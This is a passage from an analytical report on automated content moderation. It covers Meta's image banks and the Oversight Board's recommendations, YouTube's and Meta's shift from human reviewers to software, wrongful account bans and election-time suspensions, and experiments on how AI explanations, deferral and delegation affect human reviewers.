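An alarm based on appeals also works only if someone reviews them properly. The Oversight Board reports that in a later case, about footage of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review. If software handled appeals against a bank the same way, it could reject them all, and the overturn rate of zero would make a wrongly banked image look correctly banked.

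A human reviewer can cause a milder version of this problem by judging an appeal against their own decision. The Board has asked Meta to prohibit this without letting more appeals close automatically. Meta responded in January 2026, and in August it was still assessing whether the change was feasible, according to its progress table, *Oversight Board recommendations*.

### The Board's recommendations and Meta's answers

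The Board made three recommendations in the cartoon case, and Meta responded to them in November 2022. The last column gives each recommendation's status in Meta's August 2026 table.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check banked images when users often appeal and often win | Agreed in part | Complete |
| Limit the time between flagging a banked image for re-review and removing it from the bank | Agreed in part | In progress |
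| Publish the rate of wrongly banked content for each policy | Declined | No further updates |

In response to the first recommendation, Meta described an "appeals circuit breaker". It pauses action on an image after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable, so that reviewers can check the image again. Meta gave no figures for "small" or "reasonable", but the ratio for the cartoon was 42 to 1, so any sensible setting would have stopped the removals long before the 215th appeal. Some teams apparently already had the feature in 2022, and Meta expected more to adopt it.

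Once reviewers find that a banked image is acceptable, they can move it to an "ignore" bank, which prevents the system from removing it again. Because the system matches images against this bank too, the move would have protected every copy of the cartoon, including those posted by users who never appealed.

The circuit breaker still depends on users who can and do appeal. Many people in Human Rights Watch's cases could not appeal restrictions on their accounts, so a similar group would add nothing to the count. An image with only five copies might also never trigger it.

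Meta said that teams for some established banks pull out items with a high appeal rate within 48 hours for possible re-review. It refused to set a single time limit for all banks because their purposes differ. A bank of child abuse images does need more caution about releasing an item than a bank of gang emblems, but that doesn't explain why Meta can't publish a separate limit for each.

Meta's reason for withholding error rates is weaker. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people because a later step may correct an earlier error. In the cartoon case, the later steps restored 210 posts but left the cartoon in the bank. The Board had also asked for figures by policy, and a single policy can cover several banks, so Meta could have combined the banks' figures.

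The records of what Meta has carried out are not fully consistent. Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025 lists the recommendation on time limits as complete, but the later table still lists it as in progress. An older, undated tracking document from the Oversight Board records "progress reported" on the first two recommendations and classifies the third as "omitted, declined or reframed".

Even "complete" means only that Meta has finished what it agreed to do. The Board wanted Meta to disclose the appeal rates that trigger a re-check and to confirm publicly that the checks covered all banks of violating content. In its original answer, Meta said automated alerts ran across "most" banks. The Board did acknowledge in 2025 that the cartoon case had led Meta to build a system to detect spikes in wrongful removals. No public figures show how many wrongly banked images the system has caught,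 or how quickly.

### Symbols, labels and a missing deepfake

Meta's list of banned symbols carries a similar risk, because one entry affects every post that shows the symbol. Both neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans use the kolovrat, a type of swastika. Meta treats it as a violation unless the context is acceptable, such as political discussion. In the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025), Meta disclosed that it had not completed a systematic audit of two of its three groups of such symbols. The Board asked for an alarm like the one Meta had built after the cartoon case. Meta was still assessing the idea in August 2026.

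In another case, the Board itself asked Meta to apply one decision to many copies, by putting the same "High Risk" label on every post containing a piece of manipulated audio. Meta agreed in part in August 2025 and now lists the work as complete. A mistaken label would also spread to every copy, but people could still hear the recording.

Leaving an image out of a bank can also do harm. In July 2024 the Oversight Board decided two cases about AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta had added the American image to its bank, but it did not add the Indian one until the Board asked about it. Meta said it had relied on media reports, and there had been none about the Indian image. The Board noted that many victims of such images are not public figures, so they have to put up with the images spreading or find and report each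 copy themselves.

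## Moderation with fewer human reviewers: YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2026

Companies that combine software with human reviewers rarely reveal what the software would do alone. YouTube came close to revealing this in 2020, when many of its reviewers were sent home because of the pandemic. Since early 2026, Meta has been replacing reviewers with large language models by choice, and it says the change reduces mistakes.

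### YouTube's choice in March 2020

Normally, YouTube's software flags videos and sends them to reviewers, whose decisions also train the software. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. When lockdowns began, the company took part of its 10,000-person review team offline, according to a Financial Times article by Barker and Murphy excerpted in *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020).

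YouTube let the software remove many videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some of them would be acceptable. It could have limited removals to what the remaining reviewers could check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. It tolerated even more errors on violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. YouTube acknowledged that these removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

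| Quarter | Removed | Appeals | Reinstated | Removals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.9 million | 108,779 | 23,471 | 1.8% | 22% | 0.4% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 2.7% | 25% | 0.7% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | about 161,000 | 2.9% | 49% | 1.4% |

The 2019 counts come from Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). For 2020, Tubefilter (2020) gives the removals, MyJoyOnline the appeals and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* the 161,000 reinstatements. YouTube's own success rate of 25% implies the 41,000. (YouTube also wrote that removals had "more than" doubled, but the counts give a factor of 1.9.)

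Neither of the earlier quarters is a perfect baseline. Reviewers started going home in March, so the first quarter of 2020 includes some weeks with fewer reviewers at work. The last quarter of 2019 came before that, but Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* explains that the company later changed how it counts appeals and revised that quarter's reinstatements.

### Wrongful removals that nobody appealed

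YouTube reinstated almost four times as many videos in the second quarter of 2020 as in the first. It removed 1.9 times as many videos, and the success rate of appeals doubled, while users appealed about the same share of removals. A video removed in the second quarter was therefore about twice as likely to be reinstated as one removed in the first.

YouTube withdrew reviewers and began removing videos more broadly at the same time, so the figures can't separate the two effects or show that software makes twice as many mistakes as people. The mix of removed videos also changed, with child safety overtaking spam as the most common reason for removal, at 33.5% of the total. A parent who loses a family video probably has more reason to appeal than a spammer does.

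Users' readiness to appeal may also have changed. YouTube had warned creators in March to expect mistakes, which could have encouraged appeals. But it also decided not to issue strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Creators have less reason to appeal a removal that carries no strike. Unsuccessful appeals fell from 2.0% of removals to 1.4%, which fits that explanation. If some people with good cases also didn't appeal, the reinstatements understate how much the errors increased.

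Reinstatements certainly understate the number of errors. More than 11 million of the removed videos drew no appeal. If one in 20 of those was acceptable, YouTube wrongly removed about 550,000 videos in addition to those it reinstated. If they were acceptable as often as the appealed videos, the number would be more than five million. That is probably too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos a quarter before the pandemic, so a figure in the millions is possible.

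*AppealMod* (2023), a field experiment on Reddit, suggests that the number of appeals can change easily. Between April and August 2022, 880 users appealed against bans from a picture-sharing forum. The researchers asked 442 of them to complete an extra process, which took a median of just under five minutes once a user had opened the form. Only 131 finished it. If a platform added a similar form, its count of successful appeals would probably fall, which could make its moderation look better even if its decisions were no more accurate.

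YouTube's decision about strikes is the part of its response most worth copying, because it kept many wrongful removals from counting towards a ban.

### The reviewers return

In September 2020 YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. The newspaper's report, which Low (2020) reproduces in part, describes the reviewers' decisions as "more nuanced in areas like hate speech, medical misinformation or harassment".

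YouTube now removes videos at close to the 2020 rate. Google's *Transparency Center* reports more than 20.7 million removals in the second half of 2025, or about 10 million a quarter. But far fewer appeals succeed. For one later quarter, Google's *Transparency Report* lists about 9.5 million removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements, a success rate of 15%.

Part of that fall could come from an increase in weak appeals, since users appealed 5.1% of removals in that quarter. But reinstatements were also only 0.8% of removals, about half the share in spring 2020. A large number of removals evidently doesn't have to lead to as many successful appeals as it did then. YouTube says each appeal goes to a senior reviewer who did not make the original decision.

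### How quickly Meta replaced its reviewers

On March 19, 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI systems for moderation over "the next few years" and rely less on outside companies for human review. It said it would deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed the company's existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers.

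Software can spare reviewers from looking at graphic material all day, and Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the potential benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, but warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

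The change then went much faster than "the next few years" suggests. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to a Financial Times report that Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, summarises for Fortune. Meta's goal was to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first figure to 2025, but June 2026 fits better with Meta's announcement in March.)

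A review request is an item that would otherwise have gone to a person, so language models were replacing half of the human checks. Their share of all moderation decisions was smaller because older software already handled many posts without human involvement.

Some employees told the Financial Times that Meta was moving too fast, with too little oversight. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports their complaints that the models blocked or hid harmless posts and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism and denied that its main motive was saving billions of dollars to help fund its AI investments.

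### What "13% fewer errors" could mean

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. This is plausible, because reviewers under time pressure make many mistakes and some of Meta's Arabic reviewers could not understand the dialects they were judging. But Meta has published too little to show who would benefit from the improvement.

The figures come from internal tests that Meta has run since March. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the general method as comparing a system's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Presumably Meta treats the experienced reviewers' decisions as correct and scores both the model and its ordinary reviewers against them. Meta doesn't give the sample size, the languages, the rules the posts were tested against or the reviewers' error rate. With 13%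 fewer errors, the model would get 1.7% of cases wrong if reviewers get 2% wrong, but 17.4% if they get 20% wrong.

It is also unclear which model Meta tested. The company had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, and a result for one model might not hold for the other.

Even if both percentages are right, wrongful removals could have increased. Suppose reviewers and a model each judge the same 10,000 flagged posts, of which 3,000 break the rules.

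| | Reviewers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 2,400 | 2,640 |
| Violations missed | 600 | 360 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 400 | 510 |
| Total errors | 1,000 | 870 |

In this invented example, the model catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer errors, yet it removes 28% more acceptable posts. If Meta's "errors" are only wrongful removals, the 400 wrongful removals would instead fall to 348. Meta could show whether wrongful removals rose or fell by publishing them separately from missed violations.

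Errors can also fall on average while rising for a minority of users. Suppose reviewers make mistakes equally often on everyone's posts. A model that makes 20% fewer errors than they do on nine-tenths of the posts and 50% more on the remaining tenth makes 13% fewer overall. That tenth could be posts in one dialect or from one country. Meta has not published errors by group or language for these tests. In March, Aswad and colleagues urged it to publish results on how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones".

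Meta's more specific published results are about other problems. One system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Others stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details and cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. These are useful improvements, but detecting a fake shop or a cloned celebrity account is very different from judging a reclaimed slur or a cartoon about the police.

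The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they may repeat reviewers' misreadings of dialects such as Palestinian Arabic. The test could miss these mistakes, because it counts the model's answer as correct when experienced reviewers make the same mistake.

Meta's regular reports don't fill this gap because they give wrongful removals as a share of all content (less than 0.1% in a quarter), not of the flagged posts that a reviewer or model has to judge. Meta also said a bug more than doubled false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. It is starting to use AI to measure how much violating content is on its platforms, so people will have a smaller role in checking the results as well as in making the decisions.

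### Five banned accounts

In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, that it would delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud and deception. The couple had nearly a million followers. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. The New York Times reported her story in July, and *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report.

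The newspaper asked Meta about five banned accounts, and a Chinese news site's summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), gives Meta's answers. Meta said it had wrongly banned two of the accounts, including Hanson's, and rightly banned one. Hackers had taken over the other two and broken the child-safety rules, so Meta considered those bans correct but returned the accounts to their owners.

One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States. Its head, Athenia Rodney, lost six personal and work accounts in 2025 over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. Meanwhile, she had to convince sponsors that the group was genuine, because its replacement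 page had only about 500 followers.

A classifier may have been right about the posts on that account and still have harmed the wrong person. Meta had warned Rodney, who lives in Atlanta, about suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. A reviewer who saw those warnings next to the offending posts would have had good reason to suspect a hacker. Meta's new systems might notice this too, since the company says one of them detected an account takeover based on a new location, a changed password and profile edits. But automated support can also help hackers, who in May 2026 exploited Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

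Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that older AI tools had made all five bans. If so, the cases aren't evidence against the new language models. Reporters also heard about these accounts because their owners complained, so the two wrongful bans out of five can't be used to estimate an error rate. But Roberts addressed only what made the bans, and much of the users' anger was about the appeals.

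The newspaper reported that AI was also deciding appeals. On its March policy page, however, Meta said that people would continue to decide appeals against account bans and that experts make the final decision. Hanson's rejection was final, so by Meta's description a person should have made it. Either a person looked at an English teacher's account and confirmed that it was fraudulent, or software made a decision that Meta reserves for people, and Hanson could not tell which. She lives in Portugal, where EU rules do not allow platforms to decide such complaints by automated means alone.

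Software that decides an appeal may repeat the mistake that led to the ban, just as two reviewers with similar training can make the same mistake. But a person can at least ask what the account is for, or notice that a fraud charge makes no sense for grammar lessons.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. The group behind it, People Over Platforms, offers account-recovery services and so has an interest in the problem. Meta had banned many of the signatories over alleged child exploitation material, an accusation that can damage someone's reputation far more than losing an account. The number of signatures can't show how many of these bans were mistakes.

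### The Oversight Board's first decision on a ban

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board upheld the ban on the user who had threatened a journalist and set out how platforms should treat people they ban. It was the Board's first ruling on a permanent account ban. Meta had referred the case itself, and the Board's rules still don't let banned users bring such cases.

Many of the public comments resemble the newspaper's cases. People wrote that Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it, or had banned them for what hackers did. Many thought that software had decided their appeals as well. Some opened new accounts to pay for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, but still got no useful help. Meta then disabled some of the new accounts because it doesn't allow banned users to open them.

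The Oversight Board wants platforms to give banned users detailed reasons, including whether automation contributed to the decision and whether a government asked for the review or the ban. It also wants users to be able to explain in writing why they are appealing, and platforms to publish data on bans regularly. The Board suggests that a long but temporary suspension may be fairer than a permanent ban when there are mitigating circumstances.

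It asks platforms to prioritise "edge cases" for human review. That could be a sensible use of scarce staff, but a model can make errors with high confidence, as the meme classifier ExPO-HM did. Sending reviewers a random sample of high-confidence decisions would catch a few of these errors and show how common they are.

Human review also fell short in this case. After the journalist's first complaint, staff removed only a post that insulted her. They removed the threats only after a second complaint. If a platform has fewer reviewers, they may take even longer to recognize that several posts are part of a campaign against one person.

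In July, Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026) quoted Board member McConnell calling the bans "not only inexplicable: unexplained". It reported that Meta would respond in two months.

### Suspensions before the US midterms

Three months later, automated restrictions affected political campaigns in the United States and Brazil. No Kings, a coalition that opposes President Trump, held a national day of action on October 17, 2026 to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, while events were under way, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and that the organisers could not post again until after 5 p.m.

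Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised and blamed a system that reacts when accounts post, share or comment very often. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different reason, saying that Meta's network security systems had detected a tool using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to read profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the earlier volume.

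Neither explanation involves what No Kings said. The suspension came from account-security software, so it isn't evidence that a harmful-content classifier misread a protest post. Meta's figure of 13% fewer errors is about enforcing content policies, so it presumably doesn't cover this software. But the organisers lost their main channel on their most important day, and the reason Meta first gave them was wrong or at least incomplete.

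Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally in a largely Puerto Rican area at the time. Meta cited its rules on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until April 25, 2027 to appeal, almost six months after the election. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the page was back by the next morning. That was quick for a Meta appeal, but the rally had already ended. Meta blamed automation for this error as well.

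Legum places the No Kings suspension in a series of "errors" against Trump's critics, including Albanian groups protesting a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. These examples justify asking Meta for data, but they can't establish bias because Legum does not count mistakes that affected Trump's supporters or people with no interest in politics. Legum also asked Meta whether the administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and the company did not answer that question.

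In October 2025, then Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Justice Department had asked Meta to take down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta did so. Removals at a government's request and automated errors can be hard for outsiders to distinguish, so the Board's request that platforms disclose both matters here.

### Brazil's electoral court and the two-hour promise

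On October 10, 2026, during Brazil's presidential runoff, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, through biased algorithms and restrictions imposed by AI. Its evidence included comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" that Meta's software had translated as "future president". (The Portuguese words, *presidiário* and *presidente*, look alike.) This mistake is serious in an election, but it was made by a translation tool and is not evidence of how Meta's classifiers judge harmful posts.

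The campaign also complained that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. Wallace writes that the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo obtained internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said that Meta had treated it unfairly too.

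The court ordered equal treatment on October 15, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day that Meta failed to comply. Four days later it found Meta's first answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had not restricted either candidate. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta had still not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. It also argued that the errors differed by candidate, which would be surprising if they were ordinary technical faults. The difference could still have had an innocent cause, such as a filter that reacts to sudden bursts of sharing and happens to affect the more active campaign. Determining the cause would require records of what the software did to both candidates' posts. Lula won the runoff on October 25, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

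In its filing, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. So the company can provide fast human review when a court threatens it with daily fines. But the promise covers only the two campaigns' advertising accounts, not their ordinary posts, and it excludes activists, journalists and voters. It also applies only after the software has acted, and the 90 minutes that No Kings spent offline would have been within the two-hour limit.

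## Experiments on people reviewing content with AI help

Meta's promise to have a person review restrictions within two hours is useful only if that person decides better than the software did. To test this, researchers need to compare the decisions of the software alone, the person alone and the two together, and they need some way to know which decisions are right. Most studies of content moderation lack at least one of these.

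### Ten comments and three kinds of judge

In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) compared how an AI system, paid moderators and users judged the same ten real comments from AOL, a US news portal. The comments included two each for violence, hate speech, sexual content, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private details). OpenWeb, the company behind AOL's comment sections, supplied the data. Its AI system first published each comment or held it for approval, and a paid moderator then made the final decision. Later, 863 registered users read the comments and said whether each should stay up.

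The AI system published seven of the ten comments and the professionals approved five. Users chose to leave a comment up in 66% of their 8,588 decisions. The AI and the professionals agreed on six comments, only one more than expected by chance.

The professionals overruled the AI on four comments, blocking three that it had published and approving one that it had held. Both hate-speech comments were among these four. Between 58% and 78% of users agreed with the AI on each of the three comments it had published, and users split evenly on the fourth.

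This doesn't show whether the professionals improved the decisions, because Barnoy deliberately treats none of the three as correct. Much of the disagreement was about when a toxic comment should be removed. In 35% of the decisions to leave a comment up, the user accepted that it was toxic but thought removal went too far. Unlike users, professionals also have to apply company policy and manage legal risk.

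Ten comments are too few to support reliable conclusions about hate speech or doxxing in general. Users saw only the text of the comments, without the article or thread. OpenWeb ran the survey and paid some of the research expenses. The data also leave out comments that the software filtered before a moderator could see them, and any uncorrected false positives would be among those comments.

### One in seven cases in dispute on Reddit

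Moderators also disagree with each other. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities over five years. They counted a case as disputed if moderators, including bots, took different actions on it. One case in seven was disputed. The share would probably have been higher if a second moderator had looked at every case, since a case that only one moderator handles can't be disputed.

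Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. In some of these, a person was presumably correcting a bot's mistake, as human review is meant to do.

Alipour and colleagues also tested whether language models could settle the disputes, and even state-of-the-art models struggled. The researchers think improving the models is unpromising, because their analysis found that disputed cases are inherently harder to decide than undisputed ones. They want expert human moderators to oversee the process. But if two experienced moderators disagree about a comment, a third can end the dispute without being more likely than the other two to be right.

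### Showing reviewers where to look in a video

Reviewers often don't have time to watch long videos in full. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that marks the parts most likely to break a rule. An early version graphed the model's scores along the video's timeline so that reviewers could jump to the peaks. A later version marked specific segments and named the rule each might break, and reviewers accepted or rejected each suggestion.

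In the test, two generalist reviewers and one more experienced reviewer, all from Google, judged each video independently, and the experienced reviewer's decision counted as correct. On ordinary traffic, the graphs raised the generalists' precision by 9.8% and the share of violations they caught by 1.4%. Marking segments raised precision by another 10.0% and the share caught by 5.6%. These are relative changes, and Google does not give the starting levels. If precision had started at 50%, for example, it would have risen to about 55% with the graphs and 60% once segments were also marked.

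The graphs also cut review time by 14% on rule-breaking videos longer than ten minutes. Reviewers took 3% longer with marked segments than with the graphs, but recorded 24% more violations per video.

Deodhar and colleagues checked whether reviewers showed automation bias by missing violations that the model had not marked or by accepting marks without checking them. They found little evidence of either. Reviewers accepted 35% of the marked segments, close to the designers' minimum precision of 40%, and 56% of the violations they recorded did not overlap with any mark.

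Those figures rule out reviewers who accept everything, but they don't show reviewers accepted the right segments. The paper describes the experienced reviewers as "looking beyond" the hints, which suggests they saw the hints too. If a hint misled a generalist and an experienced reviewer in the same way, the test would count their shared mistake as a correct decision.

Hints with a precision of only 40% can still help because a reviewer who follows a wrong one loses just a few seconds watching harmless video.

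### Explanations that changed people's minds

A written explanation can influence a reviewer more than a marked segment does, because it also gives reasons for a particular answer. Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, tested how easily such reasons sway people. They had GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, write two explanations for each of 100 tweets, one for why it was hateful and one for why it was not. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States to rate how hateful the tweets were, from 1 to 5. Three people rated each combination of tweet and explanation.

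The table gives the average ratings when GPT-3 received a simple request to explain why the tweet was or wasn't hateful.

| Explanation | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why the tweet is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why the tweet is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

A reviewer checking a false positive would see a harmless post next to a fluent argument for removing it. In that situation, the average rating rose by almost half a point. But when the prompt had GPT-3 reason step by step, its arguments that harmless tweets were hateful raised the ratings by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

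Wang and colleagues also report that the explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. They count a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three raters who saw an explanation disagreed with the majority of three other raters who did not. Some of those disagreements would have happened anyway. If each rater has an 80% chance of giving a tweet's usual label, two separate panels of three will disagree on about 19% of tweets without any explanation. The shifts in the average ratings are therefore much better evidence of persuasion than the 20% figure.

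Presenting both sides barely changed the averages, and verdicts changed less often with pairs of step-by-step explanations than with the other formats. But those pairs averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received them did not scroll to the end. Verdicts changed even less often among the other 231.

### Explanations that saved professionals time

Professional moderators were harder to mislead. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with tags on the relevant words. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

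With no explanation, moderators spent an average of 18.1 seconds on each post. The tags saved 1.3 seconds, or 7.4%, enough for a moderator to review about 1,710 posts in an eight-hour day instead of about 1,590. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster, 13 did not change and three became slower. The three who slowed down had all started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

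The text of the rule made no difference to moderators' speed. They already knew the policy, so most said they looked at the text only when in doubt, and some ignored it.

Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation, even for harmless posts that the explanation presented as violations and hateful posts with the wrong explanation. But only 10% of the posts were harmless, whereas a real queue can consist mostly of false positives, as the alerts in Lawrence did. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about reviewers who have to reject one bad explanation after another.

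The tags came from human annotations, with some deliberate errors added. The best model for writing such tags had an F1 of only 53, and Calabrese and colleagues thought that using it would have prevented them from measuring how useful correct explanations are. Their result is therefore about good explanations. A platform whose software produced worse ones might see no gain, or its moderators might stop reading them.

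### Why the two experiments disagree

The professionals at Snapchat had a policy to apply, while the crowdworkers gave personal opinions on how hateful a tweet was, and opinions are easier to shift. Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-professionals changed their minds about a post over time, even without new information.

The tweets in the crowdworker experiment were also more ambiguous. For half of them, the three original annotators had disagreed about whether the tweet was hateful. GPT-3 generated explanations for both answers on every tweet, so half of the one-sided explanations contradicted the label. At Snapchat, one in ten explanations wrongly presented a harmless post as a violation.

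The form of the explanation probably mattered too. A reviewer can quickly check a tag on "are parasites" against the post, but GPT-3's paragraphs interpreted what the writer was implying, which is harder to check. The paired step-by-step explanations would also take around 40 seconds to read, more than twice as long as a Snapchat moderator spent on an entire post.

No experiment has changed just one of these factors, so how much each contributed is unknown. The safest choice for a platform is to highlight words without adding a written argument, at least until someone has tested such arguments on professionals.

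The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* recommends leaving easy cases to the model and giving human experts model-written reasons for the hard ones. The Reddit study found that language models struggle with disputed cases, so the reasons would be least reliable on the hard cases, where reviewers most need help. Experts may resist a bad argument better than crowdworkers do, but the survey did not test this arrangement.

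### Sending uncertain cases to people

Explanations matter only for posts that reach a reviewer, so operators also have to decide which posts those are. Many let the model act when it is confident and send the rest to a person. Learning to defer is a refinement in which the system learns to predict whether the model or the reviewer is more likely to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the model on the human decision-maker's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. In simplified form, the system should send a post to a person when

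chance that the reviewer is wrong + cost of a review < chance that the model is wrong

where the cost of a review is a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If reviewers get 10% of a certain kind of post wrong and a review costs a fiftieth as much as a mistake, the system should defer whenever the model's chance of error is above 12%.

The difficulty is estimating the model's chance of error. Simpler systems rely on the model's own confidence, which fails when the model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 harmless posts by group A and 200 by group B. It is unsure about most of its mistakes on group A's posts but sure about most of those on group B's. Reviewers see only the uncertain cases and correctly clear 90% of them, whoever wrote the post.

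| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 100 | 200 |
| Uncertain, so sent to a person | 80 | 40 |
| Cleared by the reviewer | 72 | 36 |
| Left in place | 28 | 164 |

Before review, group B had twice as many false flags as group A. The reviewers were equally careful with both groups, but review reduced false flags slightly for group B and greatly for group A. Afterwards, group B had almost six times as many as group A.

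Learned deferral can avoid this because it doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence. If the training data show that the model often misjudges a dialect and that reviewers do not, the system can send posts in that dialect to reviewers even when the model is 99% sure. But this requires correct labels for those posts. If the annotators misread the dialect in the same way as the model, the data won't show the model's mistakes, and the system will keep group B's posts away from reviewers.

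### Letting people choose where the model acts

In conditional delegation, people decide in advance which kinds of posts the model may act on. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 240 crowdworkers acting as moderators. Participants searched through comments, saw how the model had classified them and chose at least ten keywords. The model then reported only comments that contained one of those keywords and that it judged toxic. For comparison, some participants wrote ordinary keyword rules, as many Reddit moderators already do, which reported every comment containing the keyword.

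The model was trained on Wikipedia comments. On new Wikipedia comments, delegation was more precise than the model alone and did better than keyword rules alone. On Reddit comments, delegation improved the model's performance but did not beat the keyword rules.

A classifier can produce many false positives on unfamiliar language even with a high confidence threshold. On the Reddit data, precision was only 58% when the researchers required a score of 0.93. When Lai and colleagues tried a version of the model in a real Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

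If moderators know that the model misreads a reclaimed slur, they can leave that word off the keyword list. The model then cannot act on a comment because of that word, however confident it is, so delegation can prevent errors that deferral based on confidence misses. Delegation also increases under-moderation, because in this experiment nothing happened to comments that matched no keyword. A platform could send those comments to people instead.

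But moderators can also choose the wrong words. Suppose that the model flags 1,000 comments containing a slur, and 900 of them are abusive. Members of the insulted group wrote 120 of the comments, including all 100 harmless ones. The word's precision is then 90% overall but about 17% on comments by that group. The experiment paid participants ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and deducted ten cents for every 100 harmless ones, so this word would still have earned them 80 cents.

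Something like this happened at least once in the Reddit data. A Pakistani user complained about being banned for writing a word often used as a slur for Pakistanis, and the model wrongly classified the complaint as toxic.

Reddit is introducing a similar tool called Rules Hub, and more than 700 communities have taken part in trials (Android Authority, 2026). Moderators write rules for a language model and choose whether it sends a matching post to their queue, filters it or removes it. They can test a rule on older posts before switching it on. Testing on older posts would help them notice a badly chosen rule, but to find the problem in the slur example they would also have to look at who wrote the flagged comments.

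### When adding a person makes decisions worse

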